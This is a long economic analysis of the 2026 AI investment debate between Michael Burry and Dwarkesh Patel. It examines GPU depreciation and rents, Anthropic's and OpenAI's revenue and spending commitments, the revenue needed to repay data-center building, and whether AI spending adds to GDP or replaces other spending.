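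Rental prices are better evidence, and in 2026 they counted against both Burry's argument and Huang's joke. On September 7 an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, up 22% from a month earlier. Jeong (2026), in *AI chip shortage makes even Nvidia's old H100 scarce*, gives $4.56 for the H100's successor, the H200, and $6.75 for the B200, a Blackwell chip. The H100, a four-year-old design, was therefore renting for almost half as much as the B200.

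Measures of H100 rents differ. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported an hourly price of $2.74 in actual deals and a median advertised price of $3.53, though the advertised figure came from only 36 listings. Rents were still rising at the end of November, when the H100, H200 and B200 were all up on the week, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Carmen Li, whose company Silicon Data publishes rental benchmarks, has said that older chips are holding their value better than expected.

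Two to three years was too short a useful life to assume for this generation of chips. An H100 bought at the start of 2023 and depreciated over three years would have had no book value since the start of 2026. Yet even at $2.74 an hour, an H100 rented around the clock brings in $24,000 a year, compared with a price of about $30,000 when new, excluding the server.

Duprey (2026), in *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?*, reports that the chip-rental company CoreWeave defended its accounting by citing five-year customer contracts and resale values of 95% for older chips. The 95% seems to come from a batch of H100s that CoreWeave rented out again at close to the original rate after a contract expired. That rate is impressive, but it isn't a resale value, because someone buying a used chip has to consider every year it has left, while someone renting it may only care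 about the current one.

### What rents in a shortage can prove

Old chips are expensive because new ones are scarce. Jeong reports that companies turned to H100s when they couldn't get enough Blackwell chips or the newer Rubin ones. Rents fell steeply the last time supply caught up. Some customers paid around $8 an hour for an H100 in 2023, but by late 2024 they could rent one for about $2.

The evidence still counts, because money earned during a shortage is real income. In August 2026 Kress told investors that she expected supply to be tight at least until January 2028, the end of Nvidia's 2028 fiscal year. If she is right, an H100 from early 2023 will have done about five years of useful work by then, and its owner's six-year assumption will have been close enough whatever happens after that.

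However, Burry's argument depends mostly on newer chips. A chip installed at the end of 2026 has to keep earning money until the end of 2032, and the shortage might be over for most of that time. It will also face more competition for less demanding work, because the four biggest spenders are buying so much more equipment than they did in 2024 that there will be far more old Blackwells than there ever were old H100s.

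Burry also doubts that today's demand will last. In *The Heretic's Guide to AI's Stars Part III* (Burry, 2026), he wrote in May that a few buyers account for much of Nvidia's sales, and that "a training and benchmarking phase that will not last" is distorting what they need. The analyst Richard Jarc had made a related argument in Roytburg's article. He thinks AI companies sell computing to their users below cost, with investors making up the difference, so high demand for old chips is weak evidence of their real value. If the subsidy stopped, chip rents would fall. But Jarc put a chip's true economic life at one or two years, and the H100 has outlasted that.

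MBI Deep Dives took Burry's Cisco example more seriously than the rest of his case. Cisco's shares peaked in March 2000, but parts shortages continued through the year, and as late as November a Cisco executive said the company saw no sign of a slowdown. Shortages can last until customers stop ordering, so a chip shortage in 2026 does not rule out a glut in 2029.

Lenders have to estimate what the chips will be worth, since they may end up owning them. According to Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026), banks and investors seem to value the chips and the infrastructure around them at less than Nvidia does. Lenders have to consider what a chip would sell for in a bad year, when other borrowers are selling too, so their estimate is a good guide to the risk Burry is worried about, though a poor one to the chips' average value.

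### The computer-leasing boom of the 1960s

On September 27, 2026, Nvidia presented a slide comparing the remaining value of its A100, H100 and B200 chips with a five-year accelerated depreciation schedule. The chips were worth more than their value under the schedule, and Nvidia's supporters took this as an answer to Burry.

This answer is weaker than it looks because an accelerated schedule puts most of the cost in the early years. The usual American schedule, which comes from tax law, leaves about 29% of the purchase price after three years. A hyperscaler that spreads the cost evenly over six years still has 50% on its books at that point. A chip worth 40% of its purchase price would therefore be worth more than the accelerated schedule implies but less than its owner's accounts show.

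Burry replied with the post "Don't Believe Your Lyin' Eyes, GPU Depreciation & Useful Lives". He quoted *The Money Game*, a 1968 book about Wall Street that George Goodman wrote under the name Adam Smith. Darth Sahara (2026), a pseudonymous writer for the Russian technology site iXBT, summarizes the passage. Investors in computer-leasing companies say that the need for computers is practically infinite and that profits will rise every year. When someone asks how quickly the companies should write off the computers, the investors dismiss it as a question from an older generation that doesn't understand the new market.

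The comparison is a good one because the leasing companies' profits, like those of AI chip buyers, depended on how soon a dominant manufacturer would replace its own product. The companies bought IBM's computers, rented them out, and often assumed the machines would stay useful for eight to ten years. Their profits looked excellent until IBM announced a new line of machines in 1970, after which several of the companies took heavy losses.

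But leasing was the whole business of those companies. Alphabet and Meta have enormous advertising businesses and use many of their chips themselves, so CoreWeave is a much closer match to the leasing companies. The story also doesn't help predict timing, because people who worried about depreciation in 1968 were right, but the new machines took two more years to arrive.

After Huang described Nvidia's equipment as durable and easy to rent out, Jim Chanos, another well-known short seller, asked in September why Nvidia doesn't keep the chips and collect the rent itself. One innocent explanation is that Nvidia makes a large profit on each sale and can put the cash into designing the next chip. But selling the chips also leaves most of the risk of obsolescence with its customers.

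### Burry's either-or

Near the end of the debate, Burry argued that if Nvidia's chips stay useful for five or six years, customers will not have to buy as many. If they are useful for only two or three, he said, "the hyperscalers' earnings will collapse". His argument implies that the boom ends badly in either case.

If demand for computing is flat, longer-lived chips mean fewer sales. Buyers who want to keep a stock of 6 million chips have to replace 2 million a year if the chips last three years, but only 1 million if they last six. If they want 9 million chips by next year, they need 3 million more on top of the replacements, so sales are 4 million with six-year chips and 5 million with three-year chips. That is a fairly small loss, and buyers may well order more chips if they expect each one to earn money for longer.

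If growth stopped, Nvidia's sales would drop from 4 million chips to 1 million with chips that last six years, and from 5 million to 2 million with chips that last three. Longer-lasting chips benefit the companies that own them but make Nvidia's sales more vulnerable to a slowdown. Burry is right to see a threat there, but it had not materialized by August 2026, when Nvidia reported quarterly data center revenue up 117% on the year before.

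Even if chips are short-lived, "collapse" is an exaggeration for the biggest companies' profits. If Meta's profits are inflated by 20.8%, as Burry estimated, correcting them would reduce them by about 17%. The effect grows with spending. Suppose Alphabet spends $200 billion a year for three years, half of it on servers. By the third year, a full year's depreciation on those servers would be $100 billion with a three-year life and $50 billion with a six-year life. Alphabet's profit was $26 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of a little over $100 billion. An extra $50 billion of pre-tax costs would reduce that profit sharply but not wipe it out.

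Finding the cash to replace chips would be a more lasting problem than the accounts. Burry complained in the debate that analysts may not know what maintenance capital expenditure is, meaning the spending a company needs just to stay where it is. For Alphabet in this example, it would be up to $100 billion a year if chips lasted three years, and changing the depreciation schedule wouldn't reduce it. Companies that only rent out chips would have to pay for replacements from rents that were already falling.

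The test also leaves out the case the evidence so far favors, in which chips run for six years but earn most of their money in the first two or three. Owners would still need nearly as many chips, because the old ones could not do the most valuable work, but those would still bring in enough to keep earnings from collapsing. Reported profits would be somewhat too high during the boom and too low afterwards, and the effect on the companies would be greatest in the first year they stopped increasing their spending.

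## Do customers pay enough for AI to cover its cost?

Whether the chips last three years or six, customers eventually have to pay for the work the chips do. In the debate, Burry repeatedly cited what he called the infrastructure-to-application ratio, which compares $400 billion of Nvidia's chips with less than $100 billion of AI products.

Burry's $400 billion figure is higher than Nvidia's revenue for any year that had ended when he wrote. Nvidia's revenue over the four quarters to October 2025 was $187 billion, including about $167 billion from data centers. Burry didn't say what period his figure covered, so he may have meant a forecast for 2026 or a total for more than one year.

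"Less than $100 billion" was true, but it made AI sales sound larger than they were. Anthropic took in nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), and press reports put OpenAI's revenue at about $13 billion. Microsoft, Google and many smaller companies also sold AI products, but nobody publishes a reliable total. Adding up the companies' own figures would count some money twice. If a programmer pays $20 for a coding tool and its maker passes $15 of that to Anthropic, the two companies' revenues add up to $35, though the programmer spent only $20.

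So Burry overstated both Nvidia's sales and the revenue from AI products. Nvidia's data center sales were about nine times the two labs' combined revenue, and including every other seller of AI products might have brought that down close to his ratio of four.

The ratio improved a lot during 2026. Nvidia's data center revenue more than doubled in a year, to about $89 billion in the quarter that ended in July. The two labs took in about $27 billion between July and September, so on the same narrow basis the ratio fell from nine to a little over three. This makes the industry look somewhat better than it is, because Nvidia's sales leave out the chips designed by Google and Amazon that Anthropic also uses to run its models.

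### A year of chips and a year of revenue

Even with the right numbers, the ratio compares this year's chip sales with revenue that comes mostly from chips companies bought earlier, when they were buying far fewer. A chip that Nvidia sells this year will earn money for several years, and it may not earn any this year if the data center is still waiting for power.

Suppose chip purchases double every year, from $50 billion to $100 billion, $200 billion and then $400 billion, and each chip lasts five years. If revenue in the fourth year is $100 billion, purchases that year are four times revenue, as in Burry's ratio. But the chips bought so far cost $750 billion, or $150 billion per year of use. The industry is still losing money, but its revenue covers two-thirds of that annual cost, compared with a quarter of the year's purchases.

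Now suppose purchases level off at $400 billion a year. After five years, the chips in use cost $400 billion a year, and if revenue is still $100 billion, the shortfall is as large as Burry's ratio suggests. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of how much the industry is losing today, but a better guide to how far revenue has to grow.

It also leaves out some of the revenue the chips generate. Meta sells few AI products directly and uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Any money those chips bring in appears as advertising revenue. On the cost side, Nvidia's sales don't include buildings, power equipment or other companies' chips.

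### Anthropic's accounts

The best evidence of what customers pay is the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public. Investors can sue a company over false statements in a prospectus, so it deserves more trust than the usual leaks about AI labs' finances. An amendment on November 2 added unaudited results for the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the filing's revenue and profit figures, and Sacra, a research firm that follows private companies, gives its spending on computing. Subtraction supplies the first quarter (all amounts in billions of dollars):

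| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.40 | −1.7 |
| April–June | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.08 | 1.0 |
| July–September | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.72 | −0.6 |

At the end of 2025 Anthropic was still taking in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. Six months later it was taking in more than two dollars and had made its first operating profit.

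According to the filing, Anthropic returned to a loss mainly because it rented $5 billion of computing at short notice, which costs much more than capacity reserved years ahead, and recorded $2 billion of charges for a program that matches employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charges, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an adjusted profit margin of 15%, but that figure also leaves out the cost of paying employees in shares. Burry criticized this practice in the debate, claiming that share-based pay cancels out about half of Nvidia's profit. Paying employees in shares does cost the other shareholders money, so a fairer figure would exclude only the donation charges.

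Anthropic also reported net losses of $80.7 billion for the first half and $23.3 billion for the third quarter, but these figures mean very little. Anthropic had borrowed from investors through notes that convert into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it owed them, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash left the company. Its operations generated $6.6 billion of cash over the nine months, according to Sacra.

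It is harder to say which costs the revenue should cover. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half, against revenue of $16.3 billion. The article's figure for research computing is higher than Sacra's total for all computing, so the two must define something differently. If the $2.4 billion is roughly right, customers pay several times what it costs to answer their requests, and most of the remaining revenue goes to developing the next model.

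At least for now, training looks more like a running cost than an investment that can be left out of the calculation. A lab that stopped training would soon have an outdated model, and most of its customers could switch. Patel pointed out in the debate that labs can earn high margins only while progress stays fast.

Growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter. Anthropic says price cuts and discounts reduced the increase by about $600 million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also blames weaker reactions to some of Anthropic's models and a strong model from OpenAI, and he expected growth to pick up again. It seems to have done so. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, reports annualized revenue of $81 billion in the updated filing, compared with an average of $68 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic also warns in the filing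 that growth may slow.

### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic has committed itself to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure. This is the total in the November amendment. Earlier reports gave many others:

- PYMNTS reported $518 billion in September, before the public filing.
- Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion with leases of chips.
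- Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, added up seven contracts and got $630 billion.
- Mowshowitz estimated roughly $800 billion.

The totals differ mainly because the October filing described individual contracts but left the total blank, so each writer chose what to include. Anthropic also kept signing contracts. Its commitment to Google's cloud business grew from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two filings, and the $895.4 billion includes deals it made after September and leases that have not begun.

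EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the official $895.4 billion total belongs to agreements that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions, which leaves roughly $680 billion in firmer commitments. The total excludes another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts without fixed amounts. About half of the $895.4 billion falls due by the end of 2030, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

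The half due by 2030 is $447.5 billion over four and a quarter years, or about $105 billion a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic roughly broke even with revenue of 1.72 times its computing costs. At that ratio, it would need an average of about $180 billion a year in revenue, more than twice its annualized revenue in October. Williams (2026) similarly concludes in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that the company needs yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup the spending. Williams thinks it will manage this easily if revenue keeps growing exponentially, but may struggle if demand for its coding agent is nearly saturated.

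Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has. At the end of June, they had agreed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases. About 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months came from customers who pay for what they use, and many of them can leave with little or no notice. But some of Anthropic's contracts require it to pay even for capacity it doesn't use.

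Still, a bad year would probably not ruin Anthropic. About $70 billion of the commitments is due in the twelve months to September 2027. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, and then raised about $119.5 billion more by selling shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). It could cover a large shortfall for several years, but investors would then be paying for the computing, which is Burry's complaint.

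### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. Its revenue rose from about $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Its adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). But the loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09.

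OpenAI's adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by the Chinese financial site 金融界. Including that pay, OpenAI spent about $23.5 billion in the quarter, and its customers paid for less than half of it.

Anthropic's operating costs in the same quarter were $17.5 billion. Together, Anthropic and OpenAI spent about $41 billion and took in $27 billion, so customers covered about two-thirds of their costs. OpenAI accounted for most of the shortfall. Anthropic came close to breaking even with similar products, so OpenAI's losses don't show that selling AI models is a bad business. But OpenAI is one of the largest buyers of computing, and its suppliers depend on investors continuing to cover its losses.

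### Two ways to count a sale

The labs' revenue figures are not strictly comparable because the labs count sales through partners differently. Suppose, for illustration, that a business pays Amazon $100 to use Claude and Amazon keeps $30. Anthropic could record $100 of revenue and $30 of costs (gross accounting) or $70 of revenue (net accounting), with the same profit either way.

Anthropic counts such sales gross, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some channels. In September 2026 the press widely reported OpenAI's annualized revenue as $70 billion, but Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put it at $50 billion. The higher figure included partners' sales in full. Most of the correction seems to have been a change of definition, though Landymore writes that people took it as an admission of weakness. OpenAI was still careless, at best,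 to let investors compare the higher figure with its earlier results.

Gross revenue suits Burry's ratio better because the ratio is about what end users spend, while net revenue shows more clearly what a lab has available to pay its own bills. The two labs' annualized revenue in the autumn of 2026 was about $150 billion with OpenAI's partner sales counted in full and about $130 billion without them.

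### Did revenue fall within Patel's range?

Patel wrote that he would be surprised if the AI labs' revenue for the whole of 2026 came in below $40 billion or above $200 billion. Anthropic's figures come from its filing. For OpenAI's first quarter, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a report of roughly $5.7 billion. The fourth quarter had not ended by early December, so the estimate here takes a quarter of each lab's latest annualized revenue, $81 billion for Anthropic and $50 billion for OpenAI (all figures in billions of dollars):

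| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 4.7 | 5.7 | 10.4 |
| April–June | 11.6 | 6.7 | 18.3 |
| July–September | 17.0 | 10.0 | 27.0 |
| October–December (estimate) | 20.2 | 12.5 | 32.7 |
| Whole year | 53.5 | 34.9 | 88.4 |

The labs' revenue passed $40 billion during the third quarter and will finish the year at about $90 billion, perhaps slightly more if it keeps growing in December. The table leaves out smaller labs, and Google doesn't publish separate revenue for its models. Together, Google's models and the smaller labs would have to take in more than $110 billion for the total to exceed Patel's ceiling, which is very unlikely.

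So Patel's forecast held. The $90 billion is a bit more than twice the bottom of his range and a bit less than half the top, which puts it close to the middle in proportional terms. But the range was wide, because the two labs took in about $18 billion in 2025 and his forecast covered everything from a doubling to an elevenfold increase.

In the earliest version of the debate, the ceiling was apparently $100 billion. The total in the table is just under that. Counting OpenAI's partner sales in full would raise it to roughly $102 billion, and adding Google and the smaller labs would raise either figure further. Under the original wording, Patel would probably have had to say that AI revenue had grown surprisingly fast.

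### Is revenue the right thing to look at?

Patel's main reply to Burry was that revenue so far is "less informative" than predictions about what AI will be able to do. Sales can't measure the value of a product that doesn't exist yet. If a B200 chip could do the work of a highly productive person, as Patel imagined, the chip would be extraordinarily cheap. Renting one continuously for a year would cost about $59,000 at September 2026 rates.

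Events after the debate give this reply some support. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, so anyone who judged the company by the earlier figure would have badly underestimated it. Clark had written in the debate that surprising progress in capabilities was already causing "massive growth in utilization".

But revenue growth was informative, even though the level of revenue was not. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in 2025. From sales figures alone, someone could have multiplied $4.6 billion by twelve again and predicted $55 billion for 2026, and Anthropic is on course for about $53 billion. The match may be partly luck, and the method can't work for long, since another two years of such growth would bring revenue to almost $8 trillion. Still, the match shows that Patel was too quick to dismiss sales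 figures as evidence.

Another gap in the argument is that a chip's owner may not be able to charge as much as an expensive professional, even if the chip can do the same work. If millions of chips could do that work, competition among their owners would push down its price. Patel himself made a version of this point when he wrote that the price of something can't exceed the cost of replacing it.

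### How much revenue would be enough?

Burry wrote of the spending that "no one is pointing to numbers that work", and then added, "Yet." A rough calculation shows what such numbers would look like. It needs four assumptions:

- Of the roughly $730 billion that the four biggest spenders plan for 2026, $600 billion is for AI.
- Of that, $400 billion buys chips and other equipment that last five years, and $200 billion buys buildings and power supplies that last 20.
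- Investors want a return of 10% a year.
- Half of what customers pay is available to repay the investment. In the third quarter Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, and some of that has to cover electricity and staff at the data centers.

As with a mortgage, equal yearly repayments cover both the return and the original sum. They come to $105.5 billion a year for the equipment and $23.5 billion for the buildings, a total of $129 billion. Only half of revenue is available for repayments, so customers would have to pay about $260 billion a year. To recover the original sum with no return, they would have to pay $180 billion a year.

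The answer depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts:

| Useful life of equipment | Yearly repayment, equipment and buildings | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $184 billion | about $370 billion |
| 5 years | $129 billion | about $260 billion |
| 6 years | $115 billion | about $230 billion |

The split between equipment and buildings matters less. Tully says chips and other gear make up around 80% of a data center's cost, and using that share would raise the middle figure to about $280 billion.

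The two labs' annualized revenue of $130–150 billion is a little over half of the $260 billion a year needed to repay one year's spending, and the chips bought in 2024 and 2025 have to be paid for too. The four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, which by the same method requires almost $90 billion a year. That is about what the two labs will take in during 2026, so by this measure their customers are paying for the 2024 equipment and nothing bought since. This comparison is too harsh, because less of the 2024 spending was for AI and because it ignores advertising and every other seller of AI products, but revenue is still well below what is needed.

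Burry said he would reconsider if application revenue reached $500 billion or more. The labs are at less than a third of that, and other companies' AI products can't plausibly fill the gap, so 2026 has not met his test. His threshold is reasonable, and if anything lenient. By the calculation above, $500 billion a year would repay about two years of building at the 2026 rate. Repaying five years at that rate would take about $1.3 trillion a year, and the companies plan to spend more in 2027.

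The timing of the revenue matters as much as the amount. The two labs' combined quarterly revenue grew about fivefold in the year to September 2026. If it grew fivefold again, they would pass $500 billion in annualized revenue by autumn 2027. If it only doubled each year, they would reach that level in autumn 2028, when chips installed in autumn 2026 would be two years old and, by Burry's estimate, close to the end of their useful life.

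## Does AI increase total spending or only replace it?

Burry had a reason to doubt that AI products would soon bring in $500 billion a year, which was that customers would have to find the money somewhere. In the debate he argued from the size of the whole economy:

1. Somebody has to buy AI.
2. Everything people buy is part of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces.
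3. GDP grows by 2% to 4% a year, so spending does too.
4. All software together sells for less than $1 trillion a year.
5. AI revenue therefore has to come mostly out of what customers already spend on other things.

"Economies don't have magically expanding pies," Burry wrote. He said AI could increase total spending only by raising productivity and creating new kinds of spending, which he thought would be very hard.

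Somebody has to buy AI, even if the buyer is an advertiser on Facebook who never sees it. But not every purchase adds to GDP. If a law firm pays for an AI subscription to help draft contracts, statisticians count what clients pay for the contracts and don't add the subscription separately. They also subtract imports. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centers had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the investment is spent on imports.

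Burry's growth range is about right for output, but it leaves out inflation, which matters because customers pay for AI in dollars. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), American businesses produced 2.5% more in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, at prices 4.7% higher, so the dollar value of their output grew by more than 7%. Output growth has also exceeded his range, reaching an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*), though it was 2.2% in the quarter before.

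The bigger problem is that one part of an economy can grow quickly even when the total grows slowly. If a $30 trillion economy grows 3% a year, it reaches $34.8 trillion in five years. If AI sales rise from $100 billion to $1 trillion over the same period, the rest of the economy still grows from $29.9 trillion to $33.8 trillion, or about 2.5% a year. AI accounts for about a fifth of the total growth.

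The size of the economy does eventually limit AI sales. If they grew tenfold again in the next five years, they would reach $10 trillion in an economy of $40.3 trillion, and everything else would have to shrink by about 10%. Growth like that is only plausible if AI makes the whole economy grow faster. But AI sales can pass Burry's $500 billion long before they reach that limit.

The people paying for data centers can recover their costs just as well from money that customers used to spend on something else as from new spending. Replacement hurts them if it reduces sales of their own older products, which is a real risk for Microsoft, or if AI sells for much less than what it replaces.

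### A $500 license replaced by a $50 one

Burry gave the example of AI replacing a $500 software license for one employee with a $50 one. He called this great for productivity but "deflationary for productivity spend", and he expected competitors to share the productivity gain.

Suppose an accounting firm charges its clients $100,000 a year for one accountant's work and pays $500 for the accountant's software:

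| | Before | Firm keeps the saving | Competition passes it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients pay the firm | $100,000 | $100,000 | $99,550 |
| Firm pays for software | $500 | $50 | $50 |
| Firm has left for wages and profit | $99,500 | $99,950 | $99,500 |
| Clients have left to spend elsewhere | $0 | $0 | $450 |
| Total spending by clients | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Burry is right that software revenue falls by 90% and that the firm's extra $450 in profit won't last if its rivals can buy the same software. Competition will then lower prices until the firm's clients get the full $450.

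But cheap software can shrink the software business without reducing total spending in the economy, as long as whoever ends up with the $450 spends it. If the firm keeps the saving, GDP is unchanged, because the firm's income rises by as much as the software company's falls. If the clients get it, they have the same accounting as before plus $450 worth of something else. Real output rises once somebody produces those extra goods or services, perhaps the people who used to make and sell the expensive software. Statisticians treat a license that lasts for several years as an investment, which changes the bookkeeping but not the gain.

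If software prices fall by 90%, the industry has to sell ten times as many licenses to keep the same revenue. If it sells three times as many, revenue still falls by 70%. A firm with 1,000 accountants won't buy 10,000 licenses for them, so the extra sales would have to come from firms that couldn't afford the old price, or from new uses.

### The lump-of-labor exchange

Patel asked whether Burry was committing the "lump of labor" fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to do, so every job done by a machine leaves one fewer for people. It is a fallacy because machines make things cheaper, and customers then buy more of those things or spend the savings on something else, which creates work. Patel thought Burry was assuming that there is a fixed amount of software to write and that this limits what AI can do.

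The charge applies to Burry's use of the $1 trillion figure. That is what customers pay for software while programmers are expensive and nobody writes programs that would cost more than they are worth. If programming gets much cheaper, people will want many of those programs.

It doesn't fit the license example, which is about how much customers spend, not how much software they use. Customers could use three times as much software and still spend 70% less on it. Whether they spend more or less in total depends on how strongly they respond to lower prices, and neither Burry nor Patel offered any evidence on that.

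Burry replied that new markets do appear, but more slowly than "acutely incentivized futurists believe". He also pointed out that the populations of China and Europe are shrinking, and said that the United States is growing only because of immigration, which has become politically contested. Patel said that AI was arriving just in time to save economies from this "demographic sinkhole". Burry agreed, at least about medicine. He expects there will never be enough doctors and wants technology to make good care cheaper.

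The point about slow markets is stronger than the one about shrinking populations. A market that takes ten years to develop comes too late for the owner of a chip that lasts six years. Shrinking populations are a poor argument against AI revenue because populations change by a fraction of a percent a year, which barely matters over the life of a chip, and a shortage of workers makes employers willing to pay more for a substitute.

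### Software budgets or wages?

Later in the debate, Patel made a different comparison, writing that the market open to the big technology companies had grown from advertising, worth $400 billion a year, to labor, worth "tens of trillions".

He is right about the size. In the second quarter of 2026, pay made up 52.8% of the output of American businesses outside farming, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. Those businesses produce about 76% of GDP, so their workers earn roughly $12 trillion a year. That is at least twelve times Burry's figure for all software, even though it covers only the United States.

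But $12 trillion is what the work costs when people do it, and competition among AI sellers would push that price down. If AI took over a tenth of $30 trillion of work at a tenth of today's price, its sellers would earn $300 billion a year. At half of today's price, they would earn $1.5 trillion, enough to repay five years of building at the 2026 rate. Patel was treating the total now spent on wages as fixed, much as he accused Burry of treating spending on software.

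Still, the comparison with wages answers the last step of Burry's argument, because AI revenue can far exceed what customers now spend on software even if total spending doesn't increase, provided AI does work that employers now pay people to do.

### How much could AI add to growth?

Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on output also give a rough idea of how much customers could afford to pay for it. The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, who in 2024 multiplied four numbers:

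- AI could affect 19.9% of the tasks people do at work.
- Companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those.
- AI would save 27% of the labor cost of each such task.
- Labor accounts for a little over half of all costs.

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labor and equipment, by about 0.7% over ten years. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), which compares several forecasts, lists his final figures as 0.53% and 0.66%. GDP would rise more because of extra investment, by 0.93% to 1.56% over the decade, according to the summary in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026).

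The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different inputs. They expect AI to add 0.68 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth, so even their low estimate adds up to about ten times Acemoglu's total.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) goes further and forecasts a gain of about 20% over a decade. It assumes that improving models will make people 175% more productive at the affected tasks, and it ignores whether each task is worth automating. The forecast looks too high even on those assumptions. If the tasks are 19.9% of labor and labor is 57% of costs, they make up 11% of all costs, and a 175% boost would save about 7% of the total. If only 23% of those tasks are worth automating, as Acemoglu assumes, the saving falls to 1.7%. Better models alone would therefore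 roughly double or triple Acemoglu's estimate, and any further gain depends on how widely companies use them.

If Acemoglu is right, Burry probably is too. Acemoglu's formula counts the time AI saves without subtracting the price of the AI, so 0.66% of American output, or about $200 billion a year, is roughly the most that American customers could sensibly pay for it. World output is nearly four times as large, so the global limit would be under $800 billion. Sellers would have to capture almost the entire benefit to repay three years of building at the 2026 rate. But Goldman Sachs has estimated that widespread use of AI could raise world GDP by 7%, or almost $7 trillion a year. In that case, less than a fifth of the benefit would repay five years of building.

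Acemoglu's estimate may be too low, mainly because he took the savings from experiments with early chatbots, which could do much less than the coding agents of 2026. But most forecasters expect a modest effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, employees of AI companies and others. The median forecast was GDP growth of 2.5% a year, compared with official forecasts of around 2%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms all software engineers and runs factories by itself. Even in that scenario, they expected growth of only 3.3%, which is within Burry's range.

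*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic's research institute, covers the widest range of outcomes. It models three paths to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows 15% a year, and labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. These are scenarios, not forecasts, but Burry's premise about growth clearly fails in the extreme one.

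### Software companies in 2026

For about three months after the debate, investors acted as if Burry's license example were coming true. *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade* (Sunil, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 software and services index fell more than 26% between late January and its low in April. Investors feared that companies would use tools like Claude Code to write their own programs. They also feared that customers with fewer employees would need fewer licenses from software companies that charge per user. By April 9, an index of subscription software companies had lost almost 40% since the start of the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes ‘Dashed on the Rocks’* (2026).

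The companies were doing better than their shares. In March, *The Speculation That AI Will Eat Software Companies, Let’s Clear It Up* (Temple, 2026) noted that Salesforce, ServiceNow and CrowdStrike had all beaten earnings forecasts while their shares fell 21% to 29%. By early October the index was at its highest since November 2025. Analysts expected the sector's earnings to grow 20.6% in 2026, up from a forecast of 13.8% at the end of March. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against hackers, had more than doubled in value since January.

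Spending matters more to Burry's argument than share prices. American businesses increased their investment in software at an annual rate of 9.6% in the third quarter, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). This rate is adjusted for price changes, so software prices could still have been falling. But earnings would hardly be growing 20% if the price of a typical license were falling from $500 to $50.

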